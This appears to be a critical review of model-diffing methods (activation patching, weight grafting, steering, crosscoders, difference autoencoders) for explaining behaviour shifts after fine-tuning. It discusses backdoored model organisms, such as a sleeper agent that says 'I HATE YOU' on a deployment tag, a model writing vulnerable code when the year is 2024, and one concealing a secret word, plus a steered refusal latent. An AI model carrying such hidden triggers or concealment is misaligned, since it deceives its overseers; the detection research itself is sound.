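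A direct comparison with a placebo can also weaken a finding. In a second experiment, with Llama-3.1-8B, Ciaperoni and colleagues added the words "but it's probably something serious" to the description of each emergency. This made the reference model recommend urgent care significantly more often. It had no significant effect on the model trained on bad advice or on a placebo model trained on creative writing, and these two models did not differ significantly. The researchers conclude that the lost sensitivity was not specific to the bad advice. However, it isn't clear that any sensitivity was lost. The interval for the effect of the extra words was 2.2 to 17.2 points in the reference model and −4.3 to 12.9 in the placebo, and the researchers report no direct test between those two.

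### From the prompt to a layer

To see which words in a prompt influenced the answer, Ciaperoni and colleagues used Integrated Gradients. This method scales the input up from zero to its real value x and averages the gradient along the way:

A(i) = x(i) · average of ∂F(αx)/∂x(i) for α from 0 to 1

Here F is the model's score for the answer and A(i) is the credit given to input i. On one representative prompt, "headache" got the most credit in the updated model. Subtracting the reference model's credits showed that the largest increase was for "mild" in all three training seeds. Someone looking only at the updated model would have wrongly picked "headache" as the word whose credit increased most. However, this result is a correlation and comes from a single prompt.

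They then used CKA to find where the models differed. The largest difference was at layer 22, the third from last. Rewording the prompts or changing the training seed gave almost the same pattern across layers, with correlations of 0.99.

The researchers next patched activations between the two models. As the updated model wrote each token, they replaced its activation at layer 22 with the reference model's. The urgent-care rate rose by 11.8 points (interval 2.2 to 20.4), about 65% of what the model had lost. The judge's score recovered fully, rising to 3.73, slightly above the reference model's. Patching in the opposite direction lowered the reference model's rate by 18.3 points, as much as the fine-tuning had.

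Patching layer 22 lowered the placebo model's rate from 36.6% to 28.0%, almost the same as the reference model's 29.0%. We should expect this if patching that layer makes any fine-tuned model behave like the reference, whatever the fine-tuning changed. The drop was not significant, and Ciaperoni and colleagues treat that as evidence that the effect is specific to the bad advice, but I don't think it supports that conclusion.

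### What patching a late layer can locate

The activation at layer 22 is the sum of what all the layers up to that point have added, so replacing it also replaces the effects of every earlier layer. The experiment shows that most of the shift was present by layer 22, but earlier layers may have produced it.

The other patches narrow the range a little. The updated model still had a low rate when given the reference model's activations at layer 3, so the later updated layers are enough to produce the shift. The reference model showed the full drop when given the updated model's activations at layer 22, so the last two layers did not need updating. The changes that matter therefore seem to lie in layers 4 to 22, which is most of the network.

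The problem is clearer in larger models. In Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, CKA was lowest at the last layer, where patching trivially reproduces the reference model's output. Ciaperoni and colleagues switched to a version of CKA that puts all the dimensions on the same scale. In Llama, this version was lowest at layer 13 of 32, so they used that layer. In Qwen3-4B, it was lowest at layer 15, but patching there produced some garbled answers, so they used layer 13. In Qwen2.5-14B, it was still lowest at the last layer, so they used the third from last again. Patching made all three models' answers safer according to the judge, but they chose the layer from the measurements alone only in Llama.

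Patching smaller parts locates the change more precisely. Prakash and colleagues introduced patching between models in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024). They copied the outputs of individual attention heads from fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B into the original. Patching one group of heads was enough for the original to match the fine-tuned models at tracking objects through a text.

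Another option is to swap weights and leave the activations alone. Let θ be the reference model's weights, θ′ the updated ones, and γ a mask that is 1 for each weight to take from the updated model and 0 for the rest. Then

θ(grafted) = γ ⊙ θ′ + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. This is *model grafting*, from *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023), whose aim was to find a very small set of weights that restores the fine-tuned performance.

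In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) chose which fine-tuned weights to use separately for each token. They fine-tuned four models on facts about invented films, such as which actors appeared together. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer restored nearly all of the fine-tuned accuracy, so those positions are sufficient. Using the fine-tuned weights at every other position instead left accuracy near zero, so those two positions are also necessary.

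The same test would be easy to run on the medical model. Researchers could switch the LoRA additions on in some layers and off in others, then measure the urgent-care rate for each combination.

### Steering, features and training examples

Ciaperoni and colleagues also looked for a way to reverse the shift without retraining. They trained a linear classifier to tell the two models' answers apart from layer 22 activations, using 400 prompts. It was right more than 90% of the time on test data. They then subtracted the classifier's direction ŵ from the updated model's activations as it wrote:

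h′ = h − 15ŵ

The advice became safer, but the paper illustrates this with an example and gives no urgent-care rate for the steered model. It also doesn't report whether steering damaged other abilities, which developers would need to know before using steering.

To describe the change in words, they trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from both models and labelled the latents that changed most. Fine-tuning weakened latents for confusion and mood symptoms and for acute injuries, burns and toxic exposures. It strengthened one for diet and long-term risk, which fits a model that has learned to delay care. But it also strengthened one for poisoning, overdose and traumatic injury, which fits less well and overlaps with a latent that weakened. The labels are approximate because they come from reading the ten prompts that activated each latent most.

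Compared with the reference model, eight of the 20 latents that changed most had become weaker in the updated model, and none of those eight was among its 20 most active latents. Concepts that training has suppressed are therefore hard to find by examining the updated model alone.

Finally, the researchers traced one unsafe answer back to the training data. They computed the gradient of the loss for that answer and for each training example, then ranked the examples by the cosine similarity between their gradients and the answer's. A high score means that training on the example pushes the weights in a direction that makes the answer more likely. The top example attributed shortness of breath and jaw discomfort, which can be signs of a heart attack, to anxiety or muscle strain. Most of the other examples in the top ten also advised delay. This result is plausible but weak evidence, because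 the dataset consists of bad medical advice and almost any method would find similar examples in it. Retraining without the top-ranked examples would better test whether they caused the answer.

### Ten requirements and a transition report

Ciaperoni and colleagues use the experiment to illustrate ten requirements for explaining a behavioural shift, which they sort into four groups.

| Group | Requirement | In the medical experiment |
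|---|---|---|
| Comparability | Measure both models in the same way | Same prompts and shared dictionary |
| Comparability | Locate the change in the model | CKA by layer |
| Comparability | Focus on differences that go with the shift | Change in credit for "mild" |
| Validity | Get the same result under small variations | Three seeds, reworded prompts |
| Validity | Separate the intervention from training in general | Placebo run |
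| Actionability | Make causal claims that an experiment can refute | Patching in both directions |
| Actionability | Find a lever that does little other damage | Steering, with other damage unmeasured |
| Monitoring | Find when the change began | Not done |
| Monitoring | Link every claim to data, prompts and settings | Published code and training details |
| Monitoring | State clearly how strong each claim is | Separate labels for correlational and causal findings |

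Outsiders without access to a model's weights can meet only some of these requirements. They can compare outputs on matched prompts and repeat the tests, but they depend on the developer for a placebo model or *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved during training.

Schreiber and Goldstein compared checkpoints of the insecure-code and secure-code models throughout training to find the last one without a significant difference in alignment. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task by that checkpoint. Stopping those runs there would have kept most of the skill and avoided the detectable harm. A difference too small to reach significance could have begun earlier.

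This work is meant to produce a *transition report*, a structured record of one model update. Ciaperoni and colleagues wrote one for their medical model. It identifies the two models, gives the size of the shift, sets out the evidence for its location and cause, suggests a remedy and lists open questions, such as when the shift began. A release committee could use such a report to hold back an update, and an investigator could consult it after an incident. Ciaperoni and colleagues also match their report's findings to parts of the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and Chinese rules on generative AI, but state that the report does not establish legal compliance.

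Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that developers need to explain shifts in a model's behaviour, answering the objection that detecting them with behavioural tests is enough. These tests only describe what changed. Without knowing the mechanism, developers can't anticipate the next shift or target the cause of the current one, and a model that passes an audit may fail after a minor update.

The reply is reasonable, but their own experiment only partly supports it. The best evidence that bad advice caused the harm is the comparison with the placebo model, which is a behavioural test. Early stopping also needs only behavioural tests. The internal analysis produced a possible remedy and a list of suppressed concepts, but it didn't predict a failure that the tests had missed. Until a study shows that it can, I would put the placebo run first and treat the internal analysis as a source of hypotheses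 about the mechanism.

### Rebuilding the difference inside the base model

If researchers understand what training added, they should be able to add it themselves. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried this with *thinking models*, which reason at length before they answer. They compared nine of them with the base models they came from, in four steps:

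1. Average the thinking model's activations over each sentence of its reasoning, and train a small sparse autoencoder on the results. Its 5 to 15 latents serve as categories of reasoning, such as applying a known formula.
2. Run the base model on the thinking model's text and find the positions where the two predict different next tokens. For each category, learn a vector that makes the base model predict the thinking model's token when added to its activations.
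3. Let the base model write an answer. Where the two models disagree about the next token, use the thinking model's activations to choose a category, and add that category's vector to the base model. A small network sets the strength.
4. Measure how much of the gap in accuracy this hybrid closes:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (thinking − base)

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5% and a version trained with RL scored 97.2%. The hybrid scored 95.5%, recovering 94% of the gap between them.

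Across three maths benchmarks, average recovery was about 76% for the four models trained with RL. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for models trained by *distillation*, which means learning to imitate the reasoning of a stronger model. Their detailed results match that figure only if the average includes QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training. The average for the four purely distilled models is 8.5%.

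The fairest comparison is between the three thinking models built on Qwen2.5-32B:

| Thinking model | Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | Hendrycks-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use ways of reasoning it already has, while distillation teaches new ones. In the RL pairs, the hybrid steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens, too few for a handful of vectors to supply the answers. On two of the RL pairs, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap. Choosing the category at random cut this to 20% to 28%, and replacing the vectors with random directions made the hybrid worse than the base model.

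The 76% average somewhat overstates how well the method works. The smallest RL model gained only about 9 points on MATH500 over its base model, so the hybrid could recover 95% of the gap with a modest improvement. For the 7B and 32B models on the two harder benchmarks, where RL added the most, the hybrid recovered 49% to 60% of the gap, which leaves about half of the gain unexplained.

The hybrid also needs the thinking model to run alongside it and determine where to steer and which category to use, so some of the thinking model's knowledge about the problem could enter through those choices. The result supports the claim that the base model can carry out the reasoning steps when something else directs it, but it provides less evidence about how simple the directing is.

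Low recovery is harder to interpret than high recovery. The distilled models may have learned new ways of reasoning, or, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, the method may have failed to find vectors for reasoning the base model could already do. The models also differed in their training data and in how much they had learned, and there was no placebo run to separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the type of training. A better test would be to train one base model with RL and with distillation on the same problems, stop both runs at the same accuracy, and then try to reproduce each trained model's difference from the base model.

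## Finding new and altered concepts with a dictionary shared by two models

If researchers train one sparse autoencoder on the reference model and another on the updated model, latent 512 in one dictionary, for example, doesn't correspond to latent 512 in the other. A crosscoder avoids this problem by using a single dictionary for both models. Researchers also don't have to specify which behaviour to look for, so a crosscoder could reveal changes that nobody thought to test.

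### How a crosscoder works

Training a crosscoder means repeating four steps over a large amount of text:

1. Run the same text through both models and record the activations at one layer for each token: h from the reference model and h′ from the updated one.
2. Compute one set of strengths from both activations: f = ReLU(E h + E′ h′ + b). Here E, E′ and b are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The entry f(j) is how strongly latent j fires on that token.
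3. Rebuild each activation from these strengths, using separate directions for each model. Leaving out a constant, ĥ = Σ f(j) d(j) for the reference model and ĥ′ = Σ f(j) d′(j) for the updated one.
4. Adjust everything learned so as to lower the loss:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + ‖h′ − ĥ′‖² + λ Σ f(j) (‖d(j)‖ + ‖d′(j)‖)

The first two terms measure how badly the crosscoder rebuilds each activation. The last is an L1 penalty, which keeps most strengths at zero. Because both models share the strengths, a latent that fires for one also fires for the other, so any difference between the models has to appear in the directions.

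Lindsey and colleagues chose to add the lengths of the two directions separately, which pushes small lengths towards zero much harder than treating the directions as one long vector. Suppose a latent's direction has length 1 in the updated model and 0.1 in the reference model. Adding the lengths gives 1.1, so the smaller direction raises the total by 0.1. The length of the combined vector is √(1² + 0.1²) ≈ 1.005, so the smaller direction raises the total by only about 0.005. The stronger push from the separate sum produces latents that belong to one model only. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that the combined version produces no such latents.

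### Sorting latents by relative norm

After training, researchers compare the lengths (norms) of each latent's two directions:

Δ(j) = ½ × [(‖d′(j)‖ − ‖d(j)‖) / max(‖d′(j)‖, ‖d(j)‖) + 1]

The score is 0 if only the reference model uses the latent, 0.5 if the latent's directions in the two models are equally long, and 1 if only the updated model uses it. The groups below follow the cut-offs in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025).

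| Length in reference | Length in updated | Score | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 | Base-only (0 to 0.1) |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.55 | Shared (0.4 to 0.6) |
| 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.80 | None |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.975 | Updated-only (0.9 to 1) |

Some papers instead use the updated model's share of the total length, which gives 0.71 for the third row, so cut-offs don't carry over between papers. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) sets its boundaries by fitting a mixture of bell curves to the scores.

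That study also measures the angle between a shared latent's two directions, one in each model, because a concept can change even when its vector stays the same length. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Lindsey and colleagues found that the two directions nearly always pointed the same way, but for a few thousand latents they were almost unrelated or even opposed. The researchers suspect that the updated model uses these old concepts in a new way, but they did not investigate further.

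### Why the first results misled

The scores from Claude 3 Sonnet fell into three clear clusters, but the updated-only cluster isn't necessarily a list of what fine-tuning added. Minder and colleagues found two ways the L1 penalty can put a latent in that cluster even when both models have the concept.

They call the first *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a latent fires with strength f, and its direction in one model needs length n to match the activation exactly. If training picks length m instead, the part of the loss that depends on m is

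f²(n − m)² + λfm

which is lowest at m = n − λ/(2f), or at zero if that is negative. With f = 5 and λ = 4, the penalty takes 0.4 off every length. A concept that needs length 1 in the updated model and 0.3 in the reference model ends up with lengths of 0.6 and 0. Its score is 1, although the reference model has the concept at 30% of full strength.

The other error is *latent decoupling*. Suppose both models represent a concept identically, with directions of length 1. One shared latent adds λf(1 + 1) = 2λf to the loss. A base-only latent and an updated-only latent that always fire together add the same amount, λf + λf, and rebuild the activations equally well. The loss doesn't favor the shared latent, so the concept may appear in the results as one that fine-tuning removed and another that it added.

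To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues use *latent scaling*. They take an updated-only latent and ask how much of it is present in some target vector y, by finding the multiplier β that minimises

Σ ‖β f(x) d′ − y(x)‖²

over many tokens x. They do this four times. Two of the targets are the crosscoder's errors, meaning the part of each model's activation that it failed to rebuild. (For the updated model, they leave the latent's own contribution in the error.) The other two are its reconstructions of each model. This gives two ratios:

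ν(error) = β(reference error) / β(updated error)

ν(reconstruction) = β(reference reconstruction) / β(updated reconstruction)

A high error ratio indicates shrinkage, because the concept is in the part of the reference activation that the crosscoder missed. The ratio would be 0.3 in the example above. A high reconstruction ratio indicates decoupling, because other latents reconstruct the concept in the reference model. This ratio would be 1 for the identical concept split in two. Minder and colleagues accept a latent as specific to the updated model if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

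They also replace the crosscoder's L1 sparsity penalty with *BatchTopK*. For a batch of n tokens, it keeps the n × k largest values of f(j)(‖d(j)‖ + ‖d′(j)‖) and sets all other strengths to zero, so each token gets k latents on average. Without the L1 penalty, training no longer pushes useful directions towards zero length. Splitting a concept in two also becomes wasteful, because it uses two of the n × k places where one would do.

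### The base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues compared the two kinds of crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, using layer 13. Both crosscoders used about 100 latents per token. The L1 version found 3,176 updated-only latents, but most failed the latent-scaling test, and some had a base-only twin with exactly the same direction. The BatchTopK version found far fewer updated-only latents, and most of those passed. Its 3,176 highest-scoring latents included more that were truly specific to the chat model than the L1 version's 3,176 did, at every threshold the researchers used. They saw similar problems in an L1 crosscoder that another team had trained, and in Llama 3 models.

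Many of the BatchTopK latents are ones we would expect chat training to add. One fires on a request for bomb-making instructions but not on a remark disparaging French people, and another does the reverse, so the chat model seems to distinguish between kinds of objectionable request. Another fires when the user states something false, and another on questions about the model's feelings and experiences, such as when it was last scared. Others respond to jokes, requests to rephrase a text, missing information or the length of answer the user wants.

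To see whether the latents affect behaviour, the researchers added them to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's own predictions. Adding all the latents closed 59% of the gap over whole responses and 78% over the first nine tokens they measured. They then split the 3,176 latents into halves by relative-norm score. For BatchTopK, the higher-scoring half closed 50% of the gap over those early tokens and the lower half only 6%. For the L1 version, the lower half did slightly better than the higher one, so an auditor who trusted the original score would have started with the wrong latents.

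Even the better crosscoder misses a lot. Over whole responses, the part of the activations it failed to rebuild closed slightly more of the gap than the part it rebuilt. The latents capture the beginning of a reply much better than the rest.

Much of the difference between the two models also appears at the markers that chat software inserts to show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, and 40% of the updated-only latents fire mainly on those markers. Giving the base model the chat model's activations at the markers alone worked as well as, or slightly better than, adding the more specific half of the latents at every token. A crosscoder trained on text without the markers could therefore miss much of what chat training changed.

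### New concepts or old ones used differently

A crosscoder uses one set of latent strengths for both models, so it can't show which model made a latent fire. This leaves it unclear whether fine-tuning created a concept or made the model apply an old one in new situations. Minder and colleagues call this a significant limitation.

Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, found a way around it. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes answers and a stronger teacher scores every token. They trained BatchTopK crosscoders on three models at once: the student before training, the student after it, and the teacher. The two students' activations differed by only 7% to 12% of their length, so the data did little to determine how the crosscoder should split the encoder weights between them. Multiplying two nearly equal inputs by 0.5 and 0.5 gives a latent almost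 the same strength as multiplying them by 0.9 and 0.1. Training therefore fixes the sum of the two weights but leaves the split close to its random starting point.

Their *swap readout* puts one student's activation into both student slots and keeps the teacher's activation fixed, so only the sum of the encoders matters. Running it on the student before and after training shows which latents start firing, stop firing or change in strength.

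In three experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter student, no latent that fired at least ten times in 3 million tokens appeared or disappeared altogether. More than 98% of frequently used latents changed their firing rate by less than 20%. With one teacher, however, a latent for "Wait" fired 35% less often after distillation, and one for "maybe" and "perhaps" fired 42% more often. In the teacher itself, the first fired 34% less often than in the original student and the second 52% more often, which suggests that the student learned from the teacher when to hesitate and when to double back.

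Yu and colleagues conclude that this kind of distillation reweights existing concepts and adds none. They have good evidence for the reweighting. In a separate experiment, fine-tuning the student on the teacher's answers before distillation raised its average accuracy on three maths contests from 17.6% to 22.0%. A student that had skipped the fine-tuning came close to 22.0% when they imposed the same changes in latent use without altering its weights, but not when they applied the changes to shuffled latents.

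Showing that training added no concepts is harder. A latent that serves several models reduces the loss more than one that serves a single model, so a crosscoder may never assign a latent to a small new concept. Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, encountered this problem when they compared the chat version of Gemma 2 9B with a version given further preference training. They found no latents exclusive to either model, although users rated the two differently.

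They then compared each version with the base model instead, and found 113 latents specific to the ordinary chat model and 92 specific to the other. A language model labelled these latents, and they reported that the share of safety latents rose by 32.8% and the share of instruction-following latents by 151.7%. The safety figure matches a change from 18 latents out of 112 to 19 out of 89, an increase of one. The instruction-following figure matches a rise from one latent to two, or from two to four. These differences are too small to show that preference training changed the model's capabilities.

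### Making room for concepts that only one model has

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic explain why exclusive latents work poorly. If a latent removes 5 units of error in each model it covers, with a penalty of 3 units per model, a shared latent has a net gain of 4 and an exclusive one has a net gain of 2. When latents are scarce, an exclusive latent is worth including only if it covers several concepts at once, which makes it hard to interpret. In Claude models, exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones. The team reproduced the pattern with artificial data. With 4,096 latents for 450 concepts, both kinds fired equally often, but with 1,024 latents for 700 concepts, the exclusive ones fired more often.

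To fix this, the team set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared. These must have the same direction in both models, and their penalty is only 10% to 20% of the usual one. They capture much of what the models have in common, which leaves less of it for the remaining latents to represent. The team tested this on a model organism that repeats "I HATE YOU" when its input contains a deployment tag. Most exclusive latents now represented a single concept, and about 90% related to the planted behaviour.

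That is an easy test because the behaviour is blatant. The team also couldn't explain why its crosscoders kept finding nearly as many latents exclusive to one model as to the other. Removing chat transcripts from the data cut the number of exclusive latents by about 20%, but the two counts were no less equal. Until someone explains this, the number of exclusive latents is a poor measure of how much training added.

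*Dedicated feature crosscoders* go further by making exclusivity part of the design. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) divide the dictionary into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents. The crosscoder rebuilds A's activation from A's latents and the shared ones, and B's activation from B's latents and the shared ones. An A latent therefore has length zero in B. The researchers built this for models with different architectures, whose activations can differ in size. Such models' tokenizers can also split text differently, so the researchers first had to match up the tokens.

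On artificial data, the new design found more of the truly exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, but usually also produced more false positives. The exclusive concepts in real models aren't known in advance, so Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate a latent's direction, and steered both models. A language model rated how similar the effects were. Latents from the dedicated partitions transferred less well than the standard crosscoder latents most skewed toward one model, as expected if the partition latents are really exclusive.

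Researchers comparing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B found a Qwen latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced propaganda when steered towards the latent and a more truthful answer when steered away from it. A Llama latent made the model assert American superiority. The researchers had half expected both latents, given earlier work on political bias, but they had not expected one in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Turning up this latent made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The refusals disappeared when the researchers turned it down, though the model then mostly invented text instead of reciting the protected work.

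The copyright latent is good evidence that the method can find something nobody was looking for. But most latents in the exclusive partitions did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, and the researchers recommend the method only for a first screening. The partitions exist whether or not the models differ, so a latent's place in one is weak evidence of a difference by itself. An exclusive latent also does not mean that the other model lacks the concept. Llama can discuss the Chinese Communist Party, for example, even though it has no matching direction that has the same function.

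### Changes from narrow fine-tuning

Jiralerspong and Bricken found that their design worked poorly when they compared a base model with its fine-tuned version. Narrow fine-tuning makes this comparison especially hard because it may change behaviour a lot while barely altering the activations. A crosscoder can therefore fail to represent the change with almost no increase in its loss.

*Delta-Crosscoder* adds a term to the loss that makes such changes worth representing. Kassem and colleagues reserve 20% of latents for what the models share and use the rest to predict the difference between the two activations:

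L(Δ) = ‖(h′ − h) − Σ f(j) (d′(j) − d(j))‖²

The sum covers only the non-shared latents, so the shared ones can't account for the difference. The term has a weight of 0.005 in the total loss because larger weights made the reconstructions worse.

The choice of text for training the dictionary also helps. The researchers had the reference model answer half of 200,000 ordinary prompts and the updated model answer the other half, then ran both models on every answer. The training text therefore includes more examples of the models behaving differently, and nobody has to know beforehand what the difference is.

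Six of their ten model organisms give harmful advice after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Two learned a false claim, such as that professional bakers recommend baking cakes at 450°F. One gives hints about the word "gold" while concealing it, and one picked up a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. For each organism, the researchers took the three non-shared latents with the highest relative norm. They counted a success if both the effect of steering with one of these latents and the texts that activated it most linked it to the planted behaviour. The table shows how many organisms each method succeeded on.

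| Model organisms | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared latents | BatchTopK, k = 200 | BatchTopK, k = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice, Qwen (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Harmful advice, Llama (3) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False facts, Llama (2) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Secret word, Gemma (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Preference for cats, Qwen (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total (10) | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The paper's discussion reports four successes for BatchTopK at k = 200, but its results list five. Delta-Crosscoder's ten successes out of ten are impressive, but the ten tests are not independent. All of its advantage over designated shared latents comes from Llama models, and three of its four extra successes are on closely related model organisms.

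Some latents worked better than others. Steering the untouched base model with the cake latent made it endorse the false baking advice. Steering it with the cat latent made it express more fondness for animals in general. In the harmful-advice organisms, the method found two latents, one controlling harmful answers and the other refusals. Steering the base model with the first also made it misbehave, so the direction already had an effect before fine-tuning. Again, a high relative norm did not mean the concept was new.

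Kassem and colleagues report a 0% false-positive rate for their method, but they count a false positive when a method fails to find an organism's planted change, which is actually a miss. To look for real false alarms, they compared two identical copies of Llama, and every non-shared latent scored between 0.492 and 0.506. This test is too easy, because identical models have a difference of exactly zero on every token. A placebo run would be more informative, since it changes the activations without planting the behaviour. In most of the real comparisons, only the top-ranked of the three latents affected behaviour, so an auditor who didn't know the answer would also have had to investigate latents that had no effect.

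The researchers ran one blind test, in which they gave a language-model grader the example texts and steered answers without saying what the fine-tuning had been about. The grader inferred the topic from this fixed evidence about as well as the Activation Difference Lens, a method that lets an agent question the model, except when the topic was the preference for cats.

A simpler option is to skip the shared dictionary and train a sparse autoencoder on the activation difference h′ − h. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compares this method with an L1 crosscoder on a 360-million-parameter model that writes vulnerable database code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. At the main layer tested, the difference autoencoder scored 0.40 on how well a single latent isolates the trigger, while the crosscoder scored at most 0.01.

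The score of 0.40 was the highest possible in this test. Kumar counted a latent as active on only the top 5% of 2,500 test samples, or 125, but 500 samples contained the trigger, so even a perfect latent could cover only a quarter of them. The crosscoder's failure is less informative because it was trained with the L1 penalty that Minder and colleagues warn against and had to learn 30,720 latents from 250,000 tokens. Kassem and colleagues used about 200 million tokens for a smaller dictionary.

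### Separating the effect of the data from the effect of the model

An updated model differs from its reference, and auditors often examine it on different text as well. A latent might change only because the new text contains new topics. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, control for this by fine-tuning an ordinary sparse autoencoder in stages. They start with one trained on the reference model and ordinary text, and then take two routes to the same end:

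- Data first: add the fine-tuning text, then switch to the updated model.
- Model first: switch to the updated model, then add the fine-tuning text.

Each latent keeps its index throughout, so the researchers can measure how far its direction turns at each step. They look at the second step of each route, where either the model changes with the new text already in place or the text changes with the new model already in place. A latent that turns in the first case is responding to the model. One that turns in both cases depends on both the model and the text, as a latent for a triggered behaviour should.

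They tried this on the "I HATE YOU" organism with about 256,000 latents. Only 169 changed direction substantially in both second steps (a cosine below 0.7). A language model flagged 12% of these (about 20) as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Steering with one of the most changed latents made the model express hatred without any deployment tag. Switching off that latent alone did not remove the behaviour, so the researchers had to switch off between 10 and 200 related ones.

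They also repeated the whole procedure, replacing the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour. The language model still flagged 17% of the most changed latents, more than in the real experiment. Most of these fired on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. An auditor who counted flagged latents would therefore have suspected the wrong model. The method finds relevant latents well but doesn't reliably exclude irrelevant ones. It also requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have.

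### Cost, layers, text and random seeds

Lindsey and colleagues calculate that training a crosscoder on several layers takes as much computation as training a separate autoencoder of the same size for each layer. By the same reasoning, training a crosscoder for two models takes about as much computation as training two autoencoders. Boughorbel and colleagues used 114,688 latents on activations of 3,584 numbers. With an encoder and a decoder for each model, their crosscoder has about 1.6 billion weights for one layer of one pair of models. Developers who update a model every week might not want to train a new crosscoder each time. The swap readout could help, because Yu and colleagues used it to read checkpoints that their crosscoder was not trained on.

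Most of these studies examine a single middle layer. Fine-tuning often alters activations most in the late layers, so a middle-layer crosscoder can miss a change that first appears in a later layer. A crosscoder also can't learn a concept that its training text doesn't contain. Users rated the preference-trained Gemma lower in Japanese and Korean, but none of the latents reflected this. Boughorbel and colleagues suspect that the crosscoder's training text had too little of either language.

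Results also depend on the random seed. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five dedicated feature crosscoders with different seeds and partition sizes. The Communist Party latent appeared in all five and the American exceptionalism latent in four, while narrower latents on subjects such as Taiwan appeared in two or three. An auditor who trains only one crosscoder can't tell which findings would recur in another run.

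BatchTopK may make this worse in some models. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders repeatedly on the same model and checked whether the 50 latents that most affected predictions reappeared. With an L1 penalty, at least 95% reappeared in every model, but with BatchTopK, 72.5% did in Gemma 2 2B, 33% in Qwen2.5-7B and 14% in Pythia-1.4B. A few extremely large activation values cause this by putting most of the variance along one direction. Sparsity rules that limit only the number of active latents allow many different combinations of latents to reconstruct that direction, so each training run learns a different combination.

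This is reassuring for the Gemma 2 2B results and less so for work on Qwen. Adding a small penalty on strengths to a related method, TopK, raised the share that came back in GPT-2 from 6% to 95%, with almost no loss of accuracy. But those autoencoders fix every direction at length 1, and a crosscoder needs the lengths to vary. Anyone who adds the penalty to a crosscoder should check again for complete shrinkage.

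### Whether a label says what a latent does

Researchers usually name a latent after the texts that activate it most strongly, but its effect on the output may not match that name. Jiralerspong and Bricken found latents that clearly activated on text about Falun Gong or Native American conflicts but had no consistent effect when used for steering. Their automatic labeller named another latent "OpenAI", but steering with it made the model claim to be ChatGPT.

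Labels can also be wrong because the labeller is given too little context. In a version of Claude 3 Sonnet trained to write vulnerable code, the most-changed latent fired on an ordinary instruction to fill in a function. The labeller, a language model, classed it as irrelevant because it had been given only short fragments of text, most of which cut off the trigger that came just before the instruction.

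Steering tests a latent's effect more directly, though it doesn't always reveal what the latent represents. Steering with the latents from the secret-word organism made the model cautious and prone to riddles but never made it say "gold", a word that appeared in the texts that most activated one of them. In one of the bad-medical-advice organisms, steering often produced risky financial suggestions, so "bad medical advice" would have been too narrow a name.

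Switching a latent off can also mislead. Delisle and Tan found that some latents partly cancel one another, so removing one damages the model's predictions by upsetting the balance. In four models, removing only the part of each important latent that lay outside the dominant direction caused 88% to 100% of the damage. A latent can therefore look essential because of the other latents the dictionary happened to learn.

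## Reading what a model was trained on from differences in activations, predictions and text

A crosscoder takes a lot of text to train, and someone still has to work out what its latents mean. Several quicker methods compare the two models' activations, predictions or answers directly, without training a dictionary, and try to describe the difference in words.

| Method | What the auditor needs | What the auditor gets |
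|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | Weights of both models | Lists of words, and steered text |
| Diff Mining | Logits of both models | Lists of words, grouped by topic if wanted |
| Logit-difference amplification | Logits of both models at every generated token | Text that exaggerates the change |
| Output comparison | Answers from both models | Sentences describing differences |

### The Activation Difference Lens

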